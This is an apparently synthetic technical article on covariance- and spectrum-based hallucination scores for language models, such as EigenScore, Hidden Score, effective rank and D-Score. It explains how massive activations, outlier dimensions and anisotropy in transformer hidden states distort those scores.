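# How outlier dimensions and anisotropy in transformer hidden states distort covariance-based hallucination scores

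## Hallucination scores computed from the spectrum of hidden states

A language model hallucinates when it produces fluent text that is false or that the available evidence doesn't support. Some detectors look claims up in a database or use a second model to judge them. Spectral scores use only the model's hidden states, the intermediate vectors it computes while processing text. Each score is a single number, per question or per response, computed from the eigenvalues or singular values (the spectrum) of a matrix built from these vectors. Most spectral scores need no training, only a few labelled examples to choose a layer and a threshold.

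Hidden states are very uneven in transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A few values are enormous, some coordinates are large for almost every word, and nearly all the vectors share a large common component. Any of these can dominate the spectrum. How they affect a score depends on what goes into the matrix and how the score uses it.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

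A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of d numbers for each. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and the vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Llama-2-7B, a model that turns up often in this literature, has 32 layers and d = 4,096. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, a 2024 conference paper, write the step from one layer to the next as

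H(l+1) = H(l) + A(l+1) + M(l+1)

leaving out some normalization. H(l) collects the hidden states of all tokens after layer l. A is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and M comes from a small network that treats each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Since layers add to it instead of replacing it, a very large value that one layer writes stays in the later hidden states until some other layer cancels it.

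Researchers can get hidden states for an existing text with little compute by feeding the text through the model in a single pass and recording the vectors, a procedure called teacher forcing. The text can come from a different model.

### What the eigenvalues measure

Let H be the d × m matrix whose columns are m hidden states of dimension d. The Gram matrix G = HᵀH is m × m, and its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of hidden states i and j. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the hidden states.

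Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of H. The square of the first, σ₁², is the largest total squared length that the vectors have along any single direction. The square of the second, σ₂², is the largest along any direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. These squares are the eigenvalues of G, λᵢ = σᵢ², and they add up to the total squared length of all the vectors.

Suppose two vectors each have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.9. Their Gram matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. If the vectors were perpendicular, both eigenvalues would be 1. The eigenvalues sum to 2 in both cases, but when the vectors are similar, most of that total lies along one direction.

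Several formulas turn that split into a single number. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, which is 0.19 for the similar pair and 1 for the perpendicular pair. It equals the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. Its logarithm, the log-determinant, is the sum of the logs of the eigenvalues. Another measure is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry the variation. One form of it is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, after they are divided by their total and treated as probabilities. This is 2 for the perpendicular pair and about 1.2 for the similar pair.

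A covariance matrix, unlike a Gram matrix, is computed after subtracting the mean, but authors use "covariance" loosely. Sriramanan and colleagues, for example, call HᵀH a covariance matrix although they don't subtract the mean.

### One vector per answer, or one vector per token

Researchers compute these scores from two different kinds of hidden-state matrix. To build the first, they sample K answers to the same question, usually about ten, and keep one hidden state per answer as a column. The spectrum of this matrix describes how much the answers differ from each other. The second matrix contains the hidden states of all T tokens in a single response, often hundreds, with one column per token. Its spectrum describes how spread out those tokens are.

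Spread among answers has an obvious link to hallucination, because a model that lacks a fact will often give a different guess each time. The link is much less obvious for spread among tokens. Any competent paragraph varies in its topics, names and grammatical roles, and it isn't clear in advance that false paragraphs should vary more. But the token matrix takes only one pass through the model, while the answer matrix takes ten generations, and the resulting score applies to the particular response that a user will read.

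### EigenScore

The best-known score over answers comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*. They sample K = 10 answers and represent each by the hidden state of its last token in the middle layer. With these vectors as the columns of Z, they compute

Σ = Zᵀ J Z

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI), with α = 0.001

J is a centring matrix, which subtracts the average of each vector's d entries from every entry in that vector. The term αI adds 0.001 to every eigenvalue, so the logarithm is defined even when some eigenvalues are zero. EigenScore is the mean log eigenvalue of the regularized matrix, and a high value signals hallucination. LM-Polygraph, a software library for measuring uncertainty, uses the same α, token and layer in its estimator (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore*).

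Ten answers with the same meaning should give nearly parallel vectors, so most eigenvalues are close to zero and their logs are very negative. Ten different guesses should fill more directions and raise the mean of the logs. Chen and colleagues point out that the log-determinant of a Gaussian's covariance matrix gives its differential entropy, up to a factor and a constant. This motivation is reasonable but loose, because ten samples can't determine a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions.

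In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, LLaMA-7B gave the same answer every time it was asked who won the most Stanley Cups. The largest eigenvalue was 5.235 and the other nine were 0.001, the floor that α sets. The score was −2.63, which is what the formula gives with base-10 logarithms. When the model was asked where the body absorbs iron, its answers included the liver, the small intestine and fatty tissue. Seven eigenvalues rose above the floor, and the score was −1.40. The threshold was −1.74, so the detector flagged the iron answer but not the hockey answer. But the hockey answer, the Detroit Red Wings, was wrong; the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. Because EigenScore measures agreement among answers, this repeated mistake got the same score as a question about the electors of the Holy Roman Empire, which the model answered correctly every time.

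### Hidden Score

Sriramanan and colleagues apply the same statistic to tokens. They take all m tokens of the prompt and the response together, subtract no mean, and define

Hidden Score = (1/m) log det(HᵀH) = (2/m) Σ log σᵢ

They predict hallucination when the score reaches a threshold. They reason that a model has been trained on enough true text for its hidden states to differ when content is false, and that the eigenvalues summarize how the tokens' vectors relate to each other. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) describe the score as a log volume, with a larger volume meaning a more diffuse representation.

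The determinant of a Gram matrix equals the product, over all tokens, of the squared distance from each token's vector to the space spanned by the earlier tokens' vectors. The Hidden Score is therefore the average of the logs of these squared distances. It is high when tokens keep adding something new and low when they repeat, and its definition does not depend on whether the text is true.

It isn't even settled whether high or low scores indicate hallucination. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a score in the same line of work, the average log singular value of each layer's centred covariance matrix, and treats high values as a sign of complete and reliable representations, so low values would point to hallucination. The centring and the paper's focus on reasoning models might both matter, but a large volume can plausibly be read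 as either "diffuse" or "rich", and intuition alone isn't enough to decide between them.

### Effective rank and matrix entropy

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, return to sampled answers. Their matrix can hold vectors from several answers and several layers at once, again with no mean subtracted. They compute

pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

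Effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The result lies between 1 (all vectors parallel) and the number of vectors (all perpendicular and equally long). It is interpreted as the effective number of distinct meanings among the answers, and a high value signals hallucination.

These probabilities are computed from singular values, following Roy and Vetterli's 2007 definition of effective rank. The two-vector example above uses eigenvalues, which are the squares of the singular values. Squaring gives the largest direction more weight, so the similar pair has an effective rank of 1.2 by eigenvalues but 1.6 by singular values.

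Matrix entropy uses eigenvalues and omits the final exponential. It equals −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is the eigenvalue λᵢ divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. Yeats and colleagues compute it over the tokens of one response. They took it from earlier research on what the layers of language models encode and tested it as a hallucination signal, treating higher values as more suspect.

### D-Score

Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, count directions instead of averaging over them. For the uncentred token matrix of one text and a tolerance τ > 1,

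D-Score = the number of i for which σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ

Equivalently, the score is the number of eigenvalues of the Gram matrix that are at least λ₁/τ². The paper's introduction reverses this inequality, but its formal definition matches the one given here. A count above a calibrated threshold signals hallucination.

Raimondi and colleagues propose that a false claim can leave two sets of traces in the hidden states, one for the content that the text asserts and one for any information in the model that contradicts it. The conflicting traces add directions. They prove a simple version of this. If the conflict component is perpendicular to the rest and no stronger than it, and if q of its singular values lie within a factor τ of σ₁, then the D-Score rises by at least q. They acknowledge that real hidden states won't split so cleanly. The argument also covers only errors that the model has some internal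 information about.

D-Score and effective rank depend on ratios, so doubling the length of every vector doesn't change them. The same doubling adds log 4 to the Hidden Score, and slightly less to EigenScore because α stays fixed. With these two log-determinant scores, a difference in vector length between two responses can therefore be mistaken for a difference in spread.

### EigenTrack

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses spectra as inputs to a trained detector. It joins the hidden states of several layers into one vector per token, slides a window along the text as the model generates it, and summarizes each window's spectrum in 22 features. These include the leading eigenvalues, the ratio of the first to the second, the entropy, and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of pure noise. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled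 examples, classifies the sequence of features. Ettori and colleagues expect spectra to drift towards the noise pattern when a model hallucinates. Because the network learns how much weight to give each feature, it can in principle discount a distorted one, which a fixed formula can't do.

### AUROC and the order of scores

Nearly all this research reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A result far below 50% means that the score carries information but tends to be higher for correct answers.

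Only the order of the scores enters this calculation. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and neither does switching from natural to base-10 logarithms. So a distortion that shifts every response's score by the same amount does no harm, however large it is. (It would do harm to a detector with a fixed threshold, if the shift appeared after someone had calibrated it.)

A distortion that varies from one response to the next can lower or raise AUROC. Suppose hallucinated responses score 1 point higher on average than correct ones, and scores within each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5. AUROC is then about 92%. If we add to each score an independent random amount, unrelated to truth, with standard deviation 2, the average gap is still 1 point, but AUROC falls to about 63%. If the added amount happens to be higher for hallucinated responses, perhaps because they are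 longer in a particular dataset, AUROC goes up instead, and the detector looks better than it is.

The test for every irregularity and every remedy is therefore whether it changes the order of the responses. A huge value can dominate a matrix without changing that order. A value that is identical in every response may still be harmful, because its effect on the final score can depend on the rest of the matrix and so vary between responses.

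### Spectra that change for reasons other than truth

Yeats and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that such variation is a problem. They wrote templated questions and answers in three subjects (multiplication, the years of historical events, and counting words), ran them through Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and recorded the best AUROC over all layers. For the most severe numerical errors, the Hidden Score reached 92% on multiplication, 69% on history and 53% on counting, but only 57% when the three subjects were pooled. The scores varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a correct answer in one subject could easily score higher than a wrong answer in another.

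They then made copies of each response with the number in the answer changed, subtracted the copies' mean score from the response's score, and divided by the copies' standard deviation. On the mildest errors, this raised the pooled AUROC of the Hidden Score from 56% to 96%. The correction requires someone to locate the answer and produce plausible alternatives, which is easy for a multiplication problem but hard for an essay. Still, the improvement suggests that the spectrum already contained information about correctness, masked by a much larger offset from the subject matter.

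Length and repetition also affect these scores. When Yeats and colleagues made responses incoherent by repeating them with inconsistent numbers, the Hidden Score's pooled AUROC was 3%, meaning it rated nearly all the incoherent responses as safer than the normal ones. The distance formula above suggests why, since a repeated sentence adds tokens whose vectors lie close to what earlier tokens already cover. Matrix entropy detected almost all the incoherent responses, but they were also longer, and the maximum possible entropy grows with the number of tokens. When the researchers cut responses short instead, matrix entropy's AUROC fell to 39%, below chance, as expected if it partly measures length. Raimondi and colleagues have a similar concern about the D-Score, which can't exceed the number of tokens and may rise for any long or complicated text.

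The irregularities of transformer hidden states come from the model, unlike subject, length and repetition, which are properties of the text. They occur in both true and false responses. The values in a spectrum can be large because the answer is confused or because a few coordinates happened to be large in that response, and one cannot tell which from the score alone.

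## Massive activations, outlier dimensions and anisotropy

Papers on hidden states often conflate massive activations, outlier dimensions and anisotropy. A massive activation is a single enormous value that occurs at only a few tokens, usually including the first, and in one of a few fixed dimensions. An outlier dimension has much larger or more variable values than the other dimensions across most tokens. A set of hidden states is anisotropic if the states concentrate in a few directions.

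The matrix H from the previous section has one column per token and one row per dimension. A massive activation is a single cell of H, and an outlier dimension is a whole row. Either can make H anisotropic. Leaving out a token's column when computing a hallucination score removes any massive activation in that column, but it doesn't remove an outlier dimension, which runs through every column.

### Size and location of massive activations

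*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of massive activations. It counts a hidden-state value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. In Llama-2-7B, a short text gave about 40,000 values at one layer. The four largest had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2.

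All four were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and they occurred only at the first token of the text and at the first period or line break. A text with no period or line break had two massive activations instead of four. The dimensions differ between models, and sometimes the tokens do too. In Llama-2-13B, the dimensions are 2100 and 4743, and only the first token is affected. In Mixtral-8x7B, massive activations reach 7,100 and also occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of". Llama-2-70B has values above 15,000.

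Massive activations appear early and last for most of the network. In Llama-2-7B, they arise in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. They are therefore fully present in the middle layer, which EigenScore uses.

Massive activations also vary little from text to text. Over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the largest value in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the mean. Sun and colleagues conclude that the value is essentially a constant that doesn't depend on the input. The variation can still matter for a spectral score, because a standard deviation of 141 is about 700 times the median magnitude of 0.2. Even the nearly constant part of the matrix can therefore vary by more than everything else in it.

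### Attention sinks and the function of massive activations

Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever the text is about. An attention layer compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and earlier ones, then converts the results into weights for summing those tokens' value vectors. The weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant.

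Sun and colleagues traced what happens to a token with massive activations. Each attention layer first divides each hidden state by its overall size. For the first token of Llama-2-7B, two entries determine nearly all of that size, so the normalized vector is close to zero everywhere except in those two dimensions. Its key and value are therefore almost the same in every text. Queries give slightly positive scores with this key and mostly negative scores with others, so the token attracts most of the attention weight. It adds nearly the same vector to all the other tokens, which in effect is a constant term.

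To test whether the model depends on this constant, they changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. In Llama-2-7B, setting them to zero made perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, infinite and reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over other texts also did no harm, and accuracy stayed at 69%.

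In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the intervention on 18 models. They included the special start token that many models expect before the text; the original experiments had left this token out by default. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on Wikipedia text for eight of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
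| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | about 3 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |

Some models depend on their massive activations and others don't, and Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that distinguishes the two groups. The claim that the values are nearly constant was much better supported, since replacing them with their means did almost no harm in any of the models tested. Owen and colleagues also found exceptions to the rule about which tokens have massive activations, which occurred at ordinary words, including "polished" and "cold", in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models.

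Models can evidently have attention sinks without massive activations, so the link between the two is looser than the first account suggested. Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model with its normalization layers replaced by a squashing function. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, which is too small to count as massive. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly.

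### How one layer produces a massive activation

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, located the origin of massive activations in the second half of a single layer. This half contains a normalization step followed by a feed-forward block, the small network that processes each token separately. The normalization, known as RMSNorm, is

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = wᵢ xᵢ / √((1/d) Σ xⱼ²)

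The division gives every token's vector the same length. The learned weights wᵢ then enlarge some dimensions and shrink others, so a vector ends up longer than the rest if most of its magnitude is in dimensions with large weights.

Their main example is Qwen3-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, where the process happens in layer 7:

1. Before this layer, the first token's hidden state is about as long as the others.
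2. At the normalization step, the first token has an unusually large share of its content in the heavily weighted dimensions, so it comes out much longer than the other tokens.
3. The feed-forward block's three weight matrices respond more selectively to the first token here than in any other layer, and enlarge it again. The token's values end up several hundred times larger than in the previous layer.
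4. The layer adds this output to the residual stream. Later layers add updates that are small by comparison, so the vector keeps its length and direction through the middle of the network.

After layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state points in nearly the same direction for a maths problem as for open-ended prose. Shi and colleagues got the same result with texts from about 10 tokens to over 1,000. This common direction can't come from a fixed input vector, because Qwen3-4B has no special start token and its first token is whatever the text begins with.

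The researchers removed the normalization step and the feed-forward block in turn to separate their effects. Without the normalization step, the massive activation survived but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in later ones. The feed-forward block therefore seems mainly responsible for creating and sustaining the massive activation, while the normalization sets its scale. The second result slightly weakens the idea that massive activations originate in a single layer, since something else in the network could still produce large values for a few layers.

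Shi and colleagues found an emergence layer between layers 2 and 7 in all ten models they checked. But massive activations don't always emerge in a single layer. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that they build up in more than one stage in Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, and Owen and colleagues describe a gradual build-up over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT.

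Sun and colleagues suggest that massive activations appear at the first token because it is the only token that every prediction in the sequence can use, which makes it a dependable place to store a constant. Punctuation carries little meaning, so a model loses little by overwriting it. These explanations are plausible, but none of these experiments tests them directly.

### Outlier dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied dimensions that are large across tokens in general, which they call rogue dimensions. They wanted to know why unrelated words look so similar in transformer models when researchers compare them by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so they could split it into parts. For two hidden states u and v, dimension i contributes

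uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The study ran Wikipedia text through four early transformers, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and averaged each dimension's contribution to the similarity between two tokens over 500,000 random pairs. If all dimensions contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the total.

They also checked whether a few dimensions determine which pairs look similar. They removed the dimensions that contributed most, recomputed all the similarities, and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the new ones explained. The table shows results for one late layer of each transformer and for Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector.

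| Model and layer | Mean cosine similarity | Share from top dimension | Share from top three | Variation explained without top dimension | Without top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% | 15% |
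| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% | 99.8% | 99% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% | 99% | 95% |

In each transformer, at most three dimensions account for nearly 90% or more of the average similarity. In the final layer of XLNet, dimension 667 has a mean of 180, while the other dimensions average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

GPT-2 shows why the last two columns matter. Its top dimension supplies 76% of the average similarity, but the remaining dimensions still explain 82% of the variation in similarity. So the top dimension is large but fairly steady, and mostly raises all the similarities together. Removing three dimensions leaves much less of the variation explained, so at least one of the other two must vary a lot between tokens. In BERT, the top dimension alone determines which pairs look similar.

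A dimension can distort a comparison through a large mean, a large variance, or both. A dimension with a mean near zero and a very large variance would barely affect average cosine similarity but could dominate a covariance matrix. Subtracting the mean across tokens removes the distortion caused by a large mean, but not the distortion caused by a large variance.

Timkey and van Schijndel also set single dimensions to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The rogue dimensions, which dominate cosine similarity, differed from the dimensions that mattered most for the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT. The rogue dimensions correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. If the same is true of current models, a spectral score could depend heavily on values that reflect an answer's length and formatting.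 Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization, which brought cosine similarity closer to human judgments of word similarity.

Outlier dimensions are easily confused with massive activations. Shi and colleagues, for instance, credit Timkey and van Schijndel with first identifying extreme activations in GPT-2. Sun and colleagues tested whether the two overlap in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. They used a definition from work on model compression, which counts a dimension as an outlier if its values exceed 6 in magnitude on at least 6% of tokens and in at least a quarter of the layers, for more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 outlier dimensions in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them had massive activations. In other models, the same dimension could still be both.

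### Two measures of anisotropy

Researchers measure anisotropy in two ways that can give opposite answers. The first is mean cosine similarity over random pairs of tokens, as in the table above. The second is the top direction's share of the total squared length,

p₁ = σ₁² / Σ σⱼ²

where the σⱼ are the singular values of the matrix of hidden states. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use this second measure.

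Mean cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a huge first token counts no more than any other, whereas the top direction's share weights each token by its squared length. For example, if 100 vectors are perpendicular, 99 of length 1 and one of length 100, their mean cosine similarity is 0, meaning no anisotropy by that measure. But the long vector has 10,000 of the 10,099 units of squared length, so the top direction's share is 99%. If 100 vectors instead have equal length and each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the mean cosine similarity is 0.5 and the top direction's share is 50.5%. The two measures nearly agree in this case because no vector is much longer than the others.

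Real massive activations are closer to the first example. In Llama-2-7B, the two massive activations at the first token average about 2,557 and −1,507, which gives the token a squared length of around 8.8 million. A token whose 4,096 entries were all about 0.5 in size would have a squared length of about 1,000, so one token with massive activations can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the connection by removing the first-layer feed-forward block's contribution to the start token in Llama-3-8B. The norm of the token's hidden state then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, instead of growing to at least a hundred times as large, and the spectrum didn't collapse in the middle layers as it usually does. They also proved that a single vector with a very large norm must produce such a collapse (see the next section).

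A high top-direction share across all the tokens of a text may reflect a single token, while a high mean cosine similarity means that ordinary tokens share a component.

### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

A 2019 study by Kawin Ethayarajh found that randomly chosen words have very similar hidden states in several models, and almost identical directions in the last layer of GPT-2. One interpretation is that the transformer design, perhaps through attention, pushes all hidden states into a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel argue instead that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a handful of dimensions, and that anisotropy "is not a global property of the space".

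Part of this dispute does not matter for spectral scores. The eigenvalues of a Gram matrix depend only on the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, so rotating the axes to spread a component from one dimension over all 4,096 would leave every eigenvalue unchanged. A large shared component distorts the spectrum equally whether it is concentrated or spread out. The location affects the choice of remedy, because clipping and standardization act on one dimension at a time and work best when the component is confined to a few dimensions.

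The dispute is also about causes, and there is fairly good evidence that the contribution from massive activations is avoidable. Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which gave the model a built-in constant term. It reached the same loss as the standard version and developed no massive activations. Owen and colleagues also found none in OLMo-2-7B, a standard open model with normal perplexity.

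It is less clear whether ordinary tokens must share a large component. Timkey and van Schijndel broke down the similarity between tokens by dimension in four models, which date from 2018 and 2019 and are much smaller than current models. Their results show that a few dimensions can account for nearly all of the similarity, but don't show whether this holds in larger models or whether training could avoid it.

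### Differences between models

Qwen2.5-1.5B has some of the larger activations reported for a small model. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured magnitudes of about 8,000 in its middle layers. One or two directions were enough to explain between 50% and 90% of the variance there, while explaining as much in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B took hundreds of directions at every depth.

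Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, develops the same imbalance differently. Its hidden states are long from the beginning, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute to its input vectors. The model then shortens the hidden states of the other tokens, while the start token's stays long. Leaving out the start token removes the massive activations, but Owen and colleagues found that perplexity then rose from 6.4 to about 300 million. A cleaner spectrum obtained this way would therefore come from a model that no longer works.

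In the newer Gemma-3 family, some values are too large for float16, a 16-bit number format with a limit of about 65,500. These values become infinite when stored in that format, and a single infinite entry makes a log-determinant meaningless.

Massive activations are hard to eliminate by changing the attention mechanism. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, each attention head has a learned sink that can absorb attention that would otherwise go to a real token, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found massive activations at the first token. They suggest this is because the sink has no value vector and so can't supply a constant term. Consistent with this explanation, Sun and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-2 still developed massive activations when given an extra key and value fixed at zero. But adding a learned value doesn't always prevent them. When Owen and colleagues trained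 a one-billion-parameter Llama model with both a learned key and a learned value, its largest activation was 1,512, compared with 1,416 in the standard version.

Gated attention, another approach, multiplies the attention output by a learned gate, so a head can contribute almost nothing without needing a sink. Its developers trained models with the gates from the start. Shi and colleagues instead added them to Qwen3-4B during fine-tuning, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 49%, against 54% with ordinary fine-tuning. They think late changes disrupt what the model has already learned. They compared only accuracy, so the results don't show how large the hidden states would be in a model trained with gates from the start.

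The newest models in these studies, including Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS, came out in 2025. The pattern differs so much, even within the Gemma family, that anyone using a spectral score on a 2026 model should measure its hidden states first.

### Differences between layers

The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe three phases. In the early layers, the hidden states of all tokens have similar norms. The start token's norm then becomes far larger than the others and stays so through most of the network. In roughly the last 15% of layers, the ratio between its norm and that of the other tokens falls from over 1,000 to under 10, mainly because the other tokens' norms grow. Some models depart from this pattern. In Qwen3-4B, for example, Shi and colleagues saw massive activations return in the last two layers.

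Outlier dimensions vary across layers differently from massive activations, at least in early transformer models. Timkey and van Schijndel found that hardly any dimension dominated cosine similarity in the first layers, and that the effect was strongest towards the end. Computing a score from the last layers instead of the middle ones may therefore reduce the distortion from massive activations but increase the distortion from outlier dimensions.

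### Conflicting measurements of Llama-3-8B

Measurements of Llama-3-8B seem to contradict each other. Li and Subramani report that its largest single activations reach only 30 to 40, in the final layers, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that the start token's vector is at least a hundred times as long as those of other tokens. The difference between measuring single values and measuring whole vectors can't fully explain this, because Sun and colleagues also list Llama-3-8B among the models with massive activations, and their definition requires single values above 100.

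The choice of tokens probably explains it. Li and Subramani were studying how models represent words and their grammatical forms, so they recorded hidden states only at selected nouns, verbs and adjectives. If they ran Llama-3-8B with its start token, the enormous vector was at that token, which they didn't sample.

The same explanation can account for the value of 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If this model, like Qwen3-4B, has no start token, then its massive activations fall on the first real token of the sentence, which is sometimes a noun or a verb. Even a few such words would produce most of the variance. If one word in a hundred had a value of 8,000 in some dimension and the rest were near zero, the variance in that dimension would be about 634,000. That would explain why one or two directions were enough for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The main direction would then separate first words from all others.

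The depth of the Llama maximum also fits this explanation. The values that Li and Subramani recorded rose gradually and peaked in the final layers, where the values of ordinary tokens grow, while those of the start token are most extreme much earlier. This is still an inference, but recording the start token's values on the same sentences would settle it.

### Which scores each irregularity can reach

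Scores computed over the tokens of one text are the most exposed to massive activations. The Hidden Score uses every token of the prompt and the response, so its matrix includes the first token. Using only the response would exclude that token, but in models such as Mixtral the matrix might still include massive activations at punctuation marks.

EigenScore uses the last token of each sampled answer, so it never includes the first token of the prompt. It will usually avoid massive activations, but answers often end with a period, which can have one. In Llama-2-7B, only the first period or line break in the sequence is affected, and most prompts already contain one. If the prompt has neither, a one-sentence answer could end on the affected period. In models where massive activations can also occur at later punctuation, some of the ten answers might end on an affected token and others not,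 which would look like a large disagreement among them.

Outlier dimensions and a shared mean can affect both kinds of score because they are present in nearly every token. The risk for EigenScore is greatest when an outlier dimension varies with position or punctuation. Ten answers that agree on the facts can still differ in length or in whether they end with a period. An outlier dimension that varies with these differences would push the answers' vectors apart and raise the score, even though the answers agree.

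## How one dominant direction changes each spectral statistic

A token with massive activations can outweigh all the other tokens in a text combined. How much this changes a spectral score depends on the score's formula. Matrix entropy, effective rank and the D-Score compare eigenvalues with the largest one or with their total, so one very large eigenvalue can bring these scores close to their minimum. The log-determinant changes very little because it sums the logarithms of the eigenvalues.

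### A long first token forces a large top eigenvalue

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a long enough first token must dominate the spectrum. Let h₁, …, hₘ be the hidden states of a text's tokens, and let θᵢ be the angle between token i and the first token. Define

- M = ‖h₁‖², the squared norm (squared length) of the first token's vector
- R = Σ ‖hᵢ‖², the sum running over all the other tokens
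- α = (1/R) Σ ‖hᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ, over the same tokens

The alignment α is 0 if the other tokens are all perpendicular to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line as it. (It has nothing to do with the constant α in EigenScore.) The theorem is

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

Since σ₁² is the largest total squared length along any direction, it is at least the total along the direction of the first token. The first token contributes M to that total, and every other token contributes ‖hᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ. These contributions add up to M + αR, so σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

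A bound on the top direction's share, p₁, follows immediately. The eigenvalues sum to M + R, so with c = M/R,

p₁ ≥ p, where p = (c + α)/(c + 1)

To bound the entropy, let r be the number of nonzero eigenvalues. For a given top share, entropy is greatest when the other r − 1 directions divide the remainder equally. That maximum falls as the top share rises above 1/r. So, as long as p is at least 1/r,

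matrix entropy ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

As c grows, p approaches 1 and the bound approaches zero, even without alignment. For example, when α = 0 and the first token's squared norm is 100 times the combined squared norm of the others, the top direction has at least 99% of the total.

In Llama-2-7B, the first token's squared norm is roughly 8.8 million and an ordinary token's is roughly 1,000 (see the previous section). With these figures, the top share is at least 98.9% in a text of 100 tokens and at least 69% in a text of 4,000. The first token becomes less dominant in longer texts because its squared norm stays about the same while the other tokens' squared norms add up.

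The theorem allows for only one massive token. A second one counts towards R, which lowers c and loosens the bound if the two point in different directions. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to a few early feed-forward blocks and reports that the affected tokens become nearly the same vector after normalization. Their hidden states are therefore probably close to parallel, in which case α is large and one direction still dominates. If n massive tokens instead pointed in n different directions, there would be n large eigenvalues and an effective rank of about n.

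### Entropy measurements in real models

The theorem holds for any set of vectors, but whether c is large enough to matter in language models has to be measured. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues recorded the first token's norm and the matrix entropy at every layer of six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 school maths problems. The norm jumped, typically by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and entropy dropped in the same layers.

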